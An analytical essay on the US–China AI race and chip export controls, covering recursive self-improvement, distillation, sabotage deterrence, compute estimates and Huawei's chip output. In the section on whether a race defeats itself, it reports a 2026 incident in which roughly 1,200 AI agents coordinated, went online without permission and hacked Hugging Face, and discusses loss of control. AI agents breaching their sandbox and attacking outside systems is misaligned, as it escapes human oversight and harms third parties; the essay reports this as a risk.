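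Several things could keep AI from speeding up its own improvement. It has to get better at research, not only at the tasks customers pay for. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much a gain in one generation's abilities raises those of the next. The feedback loop is strong only if more efficient algorithms produce models that are better at finding further efficiencies.

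Each round also takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if every round takes equally long, progress can be faster than exponential but can't grow without limit by a particular date, however large the improvements. A training run can currently take three months or more, which would allow about four rounds a year. Developers can go faster by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much faster. A large lead doesn't require that kind of limitless growth, however. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

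Faster progress by itself widens a lead in ability but doesn't make it last longer. Suppose American and Chinese developers speed up along the same path, with the Chinese three months behind, roughly the gap between the best public models in December 2026. The Chinese would stay three months behind, but at ten times today's pace, those months would contain two and a half years of progress at today's rate. The leader would still have only three months to use its larger advantage.

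The delay itself grows only if the follower improves more slowly. The most likely cause is a shortage of compute, which limits how many AI researchers a country can run and how many experiments they can do. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. A country with a seventh of the chips could run a seventh as many AI researchers.

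It is unclear how much compute the experiments need. If they have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce runaway progress. If small experiments are enough, runaway progress is more likely, but a Chinese laboratory with fewer chips could achieve it too. It is therefore harder to argue both that software alone will produce runaway progress and that chip controls would confine it to the United States.

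### How quickly rivals catch up

Chinese developers have so far matched particular American models within months. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with comparable scores, four months later. Zhipu took five months to match Mythos Preview at cyberattacks.

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, had expected something like this. In the Council's June 2026 interview *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, he put China eight months behind and warned that a Chinese company would soon publish a model as dangerous as Mythos. However, a model can match another in one ability without matching it overall.

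Some of this speed may come from distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a great many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Both American companies compete with the developers they accused, and Anthropic's figures don't measure how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models.

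Developers can also catch up without distillation. Chan and colleagues cite DeepSeek's paper on R1 as an example of a method in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This method requires no stronger model to copy, and it works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Without the companies' internal records, nobody can say how much longer the Chinese lag would be if distillation stopped.

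Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so a company that kept its best system in-house to speed up its own research would prevent rivals from distilling it. The short lags between public models are therefore weak evidence of how quickly rivals would catch up if the leader stopped selling access to its best models.

A rival could still steal the model, because its weights, the parameters set in training, are just files. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Isolated networks and close surveillance of staff would help, but they are expensive and could drive away talented researchers. Theft would not make the two sides equal, however, because the thief would still need chips to run the model, and a country with less compute could run fewer copies.

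Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple model of several routes operating at once: theft, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and a comparable release by a foreign developer. Each route delivers an adequate substitute at some average rate per year. The rates add up, and the average wait is 1 divided by their total:

average wait = 1 ÷ (rate of route 1 + rate of route 2 + …)

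In Commey's baseline, well-equipped adversaries have a total rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years. Ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software, have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. These numbers are illustrative, but the formula shows why closing one route may achieve little. If distillation supplied 0.20 of the adversaries' 0.95, stopping it completely would lengthen their wait from 1.05 years to only 1.33.

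In the same model, a leader who keeps an AI system secret for safety gives well-equipped adversaries a temporary advantage over defenders if those adversaries find substitutes faster. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish everything, because criminals with few resources gain the most from an open-weight release and nobody can take the system back afterward.

### Turning a better model into power

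Even if a country keeps its lead while rivals copy its work, the lead still has to change what that country can do. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. AI capabilities would have to advance so quickly that other states could not keep up through their own projects. The leader would also have to be able to undermine nuclear deterrence, since Washington could hardly impose its will on a country that could still destroy American cities.

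*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of success. With "subnuclear dominance", a state might have a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure, but the rival would keep its nuclear deterrent. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrent too, perhaps by revealing where missile submarines are hiding or by making missile defense work. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that a state could gain a strategic monopoly, because he thinks other states could respond with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

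Mallaby uses the term "singularity delusion" for the belief that whoever reaches superintelligence first wins. He expects companies and armies to spend a long time arguing over liability, data and supervision before they rely on a new model. They will also need data centers and electricity to run it widely. He doesn't believe, as some people do, that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out its own deployment, because the obstacles he has in mind are human caution and office politics. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supplies of specialized materials and regulation could also slow the technologies a superhuman AI designed.

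These delays are much shorter in cyberspace, where an attack is itself software. Chan and colleagues cite cyberspace as one field where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. A three-month lead could therefore matter a great deal in a cyber conflict but make almost no difference to the number of submarines either side had at sea.

A military monopoly can also fail to benefit the country that holds it. The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Mallaby also notes that the only country ever to use the bomb did so when nobody could retaliate, and he thinks a somewhat stronger Chinese AI might even be stabilizing. He worries more about powerful models spreading to criminals and terrorists, and would consider easing chip controls a little in return for China's help in preventing that. The comparison with nuclear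 weapons has an obvious gap, because the case for a decisive advantage depends on AI helping its owners build better AI, and bombs did not help their owners build better bombs.

### Sabotage and threats

A government that expects to lose has a reason to act before the contest is over. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build their strategy around this. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the executive behind the "AI War" advertisement, but their paper warns against a bid for monopoly. A rival would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival whether or not the Americans kept control of it, so it would try to disable the project first. The authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

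Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks. It starts with espionage and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. It then rises to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Burying a data center would not protect it, because construction could take three to five times as long and a rival could interfere before it was finished. They think this standoff already exists by default. To keep it stable, they want each side to make its threats clear and build large data centers far from cities, and they want governments to open projects to inspection.

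States have sabotaged dangerous projects before, as the United States and Israel did with cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program. But according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff over AI is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Seeing enough may be the harder part. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. A rival that discovered this late might have only a few months to respond.

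The threat may also be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues find it difficult to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, and they expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They add that this could change quickly if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if developers protected their projects well enough against hackers and spies, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, and any mistake could start a war. Good security against theft would then make the standoff less stable, even though it would help preserve the lead.

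### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes in a decisive advantage should oppose racing for it. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other state, and that governments know this. If China could spy on an American project, it could keep pace, and if it couldn't, it would have a strong reason to attack.

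An AI able to defeat every army would be just as dangerous to the country that built it if people lost control of it. The sudden jump in ability that would make the country's advantage decisive would also leave the least time to develop ways to control the AI. And the few people in charge of it would have as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would threaten the democracy the project was meant to defend.

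The two authors don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, but recent events suggest that the concern is more than theoretical. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately, coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race might accept a risk of catastrophe above 10%. They contrast this with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set, before the first atomic test, for the chance of igniting the atmosphere.

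Supporters of racing reply that a lead lets a country be cautious without falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by spending extra time on safety. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic makes a similar case for chip controls, arguing that the United States can slow its own development only if China slows down too.

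Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse American terms afterward. He also assumes that Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety, but they say the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. They also share Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that American racing could provoke China into a race it has not yet joined. Their objections are weaker against Anthropic's version, which would slow both countries at once. It still relies on American developers slowing down when they are ahead, and being ahead would not oblige them to.

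Much depends on how each government values the outcomes. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. They illustrate it with invented scores:

| What the two countries do | Score for each |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 |
| Both race | 1 |
| Only one races | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is greater than one in nine. This supports the paper's claim that inspections would not have to be perfect, but the result depends heavily on the scores. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be the better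 choice, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma.

The paper also gives an example in which a government races despite the danger. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally disastrous, so they will go ahead. An agreement would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10%, and each side would need some way of checking on the other.

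Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking because they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centers that satellites can see, and to be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. The data centers are certainly visible, but the second expectation looks much weaker than it did when they wrote in 2024, because the acceleration that METR measured is happening inside a company that also sells its models to the public. Inspectors would have to work out which of the company's chips were serving customers and which were building the next model.

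## How long a chip control takes to affect AI, and how it wears off

An export control can't create a shortage of compute immediately, because it stops new purchases but leaves the chips already in Chinese data centers running. Developers then take months to build a new model with whatever chips they can still get. Meanwhile, Chinese suppliers look for substitutes, so a control may start to wear off before it has had its full effect.

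### From a new rule to a weaker model

A new rule affects undelivered orders first. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, listed the early effects of the remote-access rule two weeks after it took effect in November 2026. Nvidia had reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers there that they couldn't ship servers already on order, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. A rule that gives exporters a few weeks to comply can speed up deliveries at first, because buyers rush to get their orders before the deadline.

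New U.S. export controls won't stop chips already in China from working. Nanos and colleagues calculate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached the country. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, developers have used each generation of AI chips to train frontier models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, first shipped in 2022.

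Nobody outside China knows how many chips Chinese firms have. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two separate estimates, both equal to the processing power of about 2.8 million H100s. One is based on the supply of chips. The other is based on the processing power needed to train and run China's models, which it puts at the equivalent of at least 558,000 H100s. It reaches 2.8 million by assuming that the whole fleet is only 20% utilized, with many chips in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet online.

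The agreement between the two estimates gives only limited support to either. The 20% figure comes partly from conversations, and a figure of 40% would have halved the second estimate. ChinaTalk claims to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Still, if that much capacity is idle, Chinese firms could offset part of a cut in supply by using their existing chips more.

The last delay is the time it takes to make a model, which Erich Grunewald estimated in the comments on a forum post, *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*. He estimated 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, then 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them, so he expected a chip control adopted in 2025 to start affecting Chinese models in about 2027. It would affect the running of existing models sooner, since that requires no new training. The post argued that chip policy would hardly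 matter, but its author conceded after this exchange that export controls on chips probably would.

Forecasts made after the November 2026 rule fit a similar timetable. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, compared with about three months for the best public models in December 2026. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, relays a CNBC forecast that the gap will widen through 2027. Both forecasts also depend on American efforts to stop distillation, so if the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell how much the chip rule contributed.

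### Why old chips and stockpiles soften the blow

A simple equation describes how a cut in purchases reduces the total. Let K be the compute that Chinese firms have, d the share of it that they retire each year, and F the amount they add:

K(next year) = (1 − d)K + F

The numbers below are illustrative. The buyer starts with 100 units of compute, retires 20% a year and would normally buy 60 units a year. A control then halves its purchases to 30 a year. In the last case, the buyer expects the control and stockpiles 30 extra units first.

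| Case | Start | After one year | After two years | Shortfall after one year | Shortfall after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control, buys 60 a year | 100 | 140 | 172 | None | None |
| Control, buys 30 a year | 100 | 110 | 118 | 21% | 31% |
| Stockpiles 30, then buys 30 a year | 130 | 134 | 137 | 4% | 20% |

Halving purchases reduces the buyer's compute by well under half in the first two years. The buyer's total keeps growing, but more slowly. If nothing else changed, the shortfall would be 43% after five years and would eventually reach 50%, as the uncontrolled stock leveled off at 300 units (60 ÷ 0.2) and the controlled stock at 150.

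The stockpile nearly cancels the control's effect in the first year, but stockpiled chips wear out like any other hardware. Of the 30 extra units, 24 remain after one year, 19 after two and about 10 after five. An official who judged the control after a year might conclude that it had failed, when most of its effect was still to come.

The example also leaves out growth in purchases, which makes old chips and stockpiles less useful. Suppose the buyer's normal purchases would have doubled to 120 in the second year, and the control halved them to 60. The shortfall after two years would be 36% without a stockpile and 28% with one. AI developers' purchases have been growing quickly, so real controls may take effect faster than those in the table.

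A ban on chip sales reduces only F, but a rule on rented computing can reduce K immediately, because a data center can cut off tenants who don't own the chips they use. This is one reason to expect the November 2026 rule to act faster than earlier limits on shipments.

Loosening a control raises F, and a later ban cannot recover chips that have already arrived. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports strict controls, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025) that three million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the January rule might allow up to one million chips, about four times China's own output for the year.

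That ratio is probably too high. An H200 has similar processing power to an H100 but faster memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. By that count, a million H200s would roughly match Huawei's output for the year. Part of the difference may come from whether one counts Huawei chips that contain foreign memory.

### Why chipmaking equipment takes longer

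A control on chipmaking tools acts earlier in the supply chain. The chipmaker has to run short of tools and then produce fewer or worse chips before AI developers are affected. Epoch AI allows five months for production alone, from the start of work on a silicon wafer to the finished AI chip. Grunewald expected equipment controls adopted in 2025 to affect chip production in the late 2020s and AI models around 2030. He thought most other controls, such as those on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chip-design software, would fall between the two dates.

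The longest-running example is the ban on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* says Washington persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel the license for a sale to SMIC. Grunewald thinks the damage to SMIC was apparent as early as 2023, four years later.

In 2026 the ban still has a large effect. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that advantage through 2030 and doubts that China will have its own EUV machines before then. But CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* repeated reports that Huawei was testing a prototype EUV machine and hoped to use it for volume manufacturing by 2027.

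Equipment controls therefore take longer than chip controls to have an effect, but their effect seems to last longer. Some opponents of chip bans support them for this reason. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that broad chip bans are speeding up China's rise, but calls joint restrictions on equipment with Japan and the Netherlands "a far more effective way" to slow it.

Loopholes delay a control's effect. Fedasiuk and Torres point out that the 2022 rules let China keep buying the older immersion lithography machines that SMIC relies on. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) found in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American limits six months late or not at all. Chinese chipmakers have also bought equipment ahead of new limits. According to CSIS, the heads of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, said in July 2024 that their Chinese customers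 were struggling to "digest" all the equipment they had ordered.

### How wide the compute gap could become

Rhodium Group modeled the effects that two opposite American policies might have by 2030. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

In the strict scenario, Washington enforces its rules on remote access, stops chip smuggling and withdraws licenses for H200 sales. In the transactional scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the large US cloud companies. Washington still closes smuggling routes and ends unregulated renting in this scenario.

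| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12x, up from 6x | 17x | 5x |
| Transactional | 7x, the peak | 5x | 3x |

The 2027 figures depend mostly on American policy. Strict enforcement doubles the gap within about a year, because it cuts Chinese firms off from chips they are renting, smuggling or about to buy. By 2030, Chinese chip production matters at least as much as American policy. Strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese production leaves the same fivefold gap as a transactional policy with slow growth.

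Slow and fast growth are not equally likely, and the policy may affect which one happens. Strict enforcement leads toward 17x if controls on tools and memory hold Chinese output down, but toward 5x if controls on chips spur Chinese firms to expand faster, as critics believe. Rhodium Group thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House will probably produce a policy between the extremes, and that Beijing will keep pursuing self-reliance either way.

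### One large cluster or many small ones

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a CSIS paper by Barath Harithas, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. The gap in compute would be wider than the gap in chip numbers, since the American chips are better. But Harithas thinks these national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the best American laboratories.

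By that test China was in a better position. Harithas judged that it already had enough chips to match the largest American training cluster of the time, which used about 100,000 GPUs, and possibly to keep pace as clusters grew to 300,000–500,000. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate suggests the same. In that estimate, a dedicated cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the estimated national stock, is enough to account for model training and research in China.

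American compute is also divided among competing companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China gathers 10% of the world's compute in one national project while the leading American company holds 15% to 20%. That company would then have at most twice the compute of China's project, a narrower gap than the national one in any of Rhodium Group's scenarios.

Concentrating chips has drawbacks, however. Chips that a government moves into one training cluster can't serve customers or support rival laboratories, and companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance own many of the chips in China. Beijing's main attempt to pool computing power was modest. The target for its national network was 300 exaflops by 2025, and CSIS calculated that five American companies already had about 30 times as much at the end of 2024. CSIS added that the low target might be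 deliberate misdirection, which is hard to check.

A control might therefore reduce the supply of AI services in China well before it affects the best Chinese model. Fedasiuk and Torres say a lack of compute already keeps Chinese laboratories from serving their models to the global public. Concentrating chips in the leading laboratory would protect it less as training runs grow. Harithas expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. At that scale, a country cannot make up for a small total by putting all its chips in one place.

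### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Critics say chip controls wear off because they give China a reason to replace what it can't buy. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes this argument, as does Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* adds that Huawei executives have openly acknowledged American policy's role in their company's growth. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes China's response as a "whole-of-nation effort" to become independent of Western chip technology.

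The effort began well before the controls, however. According to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also from CSIS, a 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. In 2015, Beijing launched Made in China 2025, an industrial policy for replacing imports in key sectors. Its technical roadmap, published that September, set these targets for chipmaking equipment:

- Chinese firms would supply half of the equipment for making 90- to 32-nanometer chips by 2020, and 30% of it for 20- to 14-nanometer chips by 2025.
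- China would make its own immersion lithography machines by 2025.
- It would make its own EUV machines by 2030.

Washington began its modern use of chip controls only in April 2018, when it cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company.

China's progress since then hasn't closely followed the controls. Research spending by its largest listed equipment makers grew very fast after 2015 but somewhat more slowly after 2021, when the controls became much stricter. Chinese equipment firms still supplied only about 10% to 15% of the tools that chipmakers in China bought in 2023. Some of China's greatest successes, such as solar cells and electric cars, came in industries without U.S. export controls. CSIS therefore suggests that the difficulty of a technology predicts Chinese progress better than the severity of the controls does. Its figures leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no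 accounts and may be among the firms that have responded most strongly to the controls.

There is better evidence that controls strengthened China's wish for independence. In 2019, the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its production. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on it full-time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC then, but its managers had seen what happened to ZTE.

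The YMTC case supports the critics' account of what drives Chinese firms, but weakens the case for their usual remedy, which is to sell China more chips. If fear of future controls is enough to make firms look for Chinese suppliers, permission to buy one more type of American chip may not change their plans. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that allowing H200 sales did not appear to be altering China's push for its own chips. The 2018 and 2019 cutoffs may have had a lasting effect that Washington cannot easily reverse by selling more.

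### Huawei's output and its memory problem

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so it is the best test of the country's progress toward self-reliance. It made about 507,000 of its Ascend chips in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, and about 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Because each Ascend is much weaker, Huawei's compute output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

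Much of the early growth came from foreign parts. Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make more than 2.9 million Ascend processors, in violation of the controls. Chinese buyers also stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 memory limits took full effect. That stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026, has delayed the effect of those limits by more than a year.

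Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 once the foreign memory was gone. They expected Chinese HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026.

They were close about Chinese HBM but wrong about the total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make about 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026. Its total of 1.5 million also includes 430,000 chips that use leftover or smuggled foreign memory, 80,000 that use newly smuggled memory and 750,000 that use a slower, cheaper kind of memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

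The slower memory lets Huawei get around the control, but only partly. Huawei uses it in the Ascend 950PR, a chip designed for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request. This stage needs a lot of computation for each piece of data. To write the answer, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory over and over, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for a second version, the 950DT.

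Even the small supply of Chinese HBM is uncertain. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of its own. In early December, Huawei asked prospective customers for its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026).

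The memory shortage should ease because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding HBM production quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia will also get more computing out of each gigabyte, with its advantage over Huawei growing from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. If Huawei relied entirely on Chinese HBM, its compute output would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028.

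So the memory control is likely to weaken over the next few years, while the older controls on lithography continue to limit each chip's performance. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

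Both sides can use these figures to claim success. Huawei's output has tripled since 2024, which looks like self-reliance, but it remains a tiny share of the compute that the two companies produce, so the control also looks effective. The share matters more in a race, though the absolute amount may be enough for Chinese firms that only want to run good models cheaply.

### Ascend chips in use

Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, said that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported in October. Huawei admits that figures for Nvidia's share are hard to collect, and two governments have restricted Nvidia's sales. In September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

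This admission matters for the self-reliance claim. Controls have clearly sent customers to Huawei who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. But Huawei already sells everything it can make, so extra demand does little for its output until it can get more memory.

Chinese firms mostly use domestic chips to run models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. Tao writes in the state-run Global Times that the software for running DeepSeek's V4-Pro supports several Ascend systems. One analyst quoted in the article expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips. Another says the performance gap between the top Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", an unusual concession for a Chinese state newspaper to print.

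Training has been harder. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes much of the difficulty to Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's. That could change, according to Epoch, because Nvidia improved its software by working with demanding customers who found the faults, and the controls are now pushing China's best developers to do the same for Huawei. This is probably the most convincing form of the critics' argument, because better software would improve every Ascend chip without new memory or machines. Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

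Huawei's long-term plan is to stack two layers of processor, which would fit more transistors on a chip without finer printing. It began with a phone chip in 2026 and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding machines this requires. At Besi, a leading maker of these machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. If Washington restricted the machines now, and Grunewald's five-year delay for equipment held, the restriction would start to affect AI models in about 2031, a year after the first stacked Ascend is due.

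## The case for acting now, and how it depends on when powerful AI arrives

A new chip control takes a year or more to affect Chinese AI models, and a new equipment control takes about five. People who expect powerful AI within a few years therefore want Washington to close the gaps in its controls at once. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier AI labs expect models to keep improving predictably with more data and compute. If they are right, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. People who doubt that timeline have less reason to hurry and more reason to worry about the controls' downsides.

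### Anthropic's case for haste

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, makes the most detailed case for acting quickly. It argues that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China by 2028 if they act immediately.

The argument starts with compute. In Anthropic's view, Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few chips and too little money. They have stayed close to American laboratories by smuggling chips, renting them in other countries and distilling American models. As evidence of smuggling, Anthropic cites federal prosecutors' accusation that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If Washington closed all these routes, Chinese laboratories should fall further behind.

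The argument for acting now is recursive self-improvement. If AI helps to build better AI, a lead in compute will compound. Chips that reach a Chinese lab in 2026 would erode the American lead more than the same chips in 2028, because the lab would have two more years to build on what it learned from them.

Anthropic doesn't think the contest has a finish line. It describes four fronts: intelligence (who has the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (staying politically stable while AI changes the economy). It considers intelligence the most important and leaves resilience aside. The table sets out its two scenarios for 2028 on the first three fronts.

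| Front | If Washington tightens its controls | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | American models are 12–24 months ahead, and China matches them only in 2029 or 2030 | Chinese models are a few months behind |
| Domestic adoption | AI spreads through American industry and produces rapid growth | China puts slightly weaker models to better use in its economy and armed forces |
| Global distribution | Chinese firms compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centers run cheap Chinese models in many countries, especially poorer ones |

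To reach the first scenario, Anthropic wants tighter rules on chipmaking equipment and foreign data centers, more money for enforcement, action against distillation, and government help selling American AI abroad.

All of these measures would benefit Anthropic and other American developers. Anthropic also wanted to appeal to investors. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in November that the company was preparing what could be the largest stock-market listing ever. A longer lead over cheap Chinese rivals would presumably make its shares worth more.

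The size of the promised lead is the weakest part of the case. Anthropic doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. The best public Chinese model was about three months behind in December 2026, so the lag would have to quadruple to reach 12 months. The U.S. government restricted rented compute that November, as Anthropic had asked, and one forecast made afterward put the future lag at up to nine months.

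Anthropic also expects that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". That may be true of cyberattacks, but it is hard to reconcile with Kahl and Mitre's complaint that American security agencies are slow to buy new technology.

### Three questions and eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, who wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in 2022, has since proposed a way to choose policies without knowing how AI will develop. He wrote it with Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government. Their Foreign Affairs essay of January 2026, which the site Kritik Bakis republished as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks three questions:

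- Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or will it reach a limit for a long period?
- Will breakthroughs be hard for rivals to copy?
- Is China truly racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and copying American advances later?

The three questions each have two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds. For some of these worlds, Sullivan and Feldman don't discuss export controls directly, so the last column gives their most closely related advice.

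| World | Superintelligence? | Hard to copy? | China racing? | Advice on chips, or the nearest to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tighten controls as far as officials can enforce them |
| Two | Yes | Yes | No | Protect compute, model weights and key researchers |
| Three | Yes | No | Yes | Use controls to buy time, unless China has its own good chips |
| Four | Yes | No | No | Invest in robotics and spread American systems abroad |
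| Five | No | Yes | Yes | Keep controls, but don't let them hinder sales to other countries |
| Six | No | Yes | No | Give partners access, but keep the critical parts at home |
| Seven | No | No | Yes | Expect less from controls, which may even get in the way of exports |
| Eight | No | No | No | Make American and allied systems the default abroad |

In World One, whoever reaches superintelligence first might keep the advantage permanently. Sullivan and Feldman would restrict every layer of the chip supply chain and work with allies to stop China from getting around the rules. They would protect data centers and model weights against theft and sabotage, and consider a government program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They would also explore an agreement with Beijing to slow down, though they expect it to be fragile.

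In World Seven, nearly the opposite policy makes sense. AI is useful but limited, and everyone can copy it, so the advantage goes to the country whose systems spread fastest. Washington would help pay for data centers in other countries and perhaps give away safe versions of important models. Strict chip controls would achieve little, since China could quickly reproduce whatever they were meant to protect.

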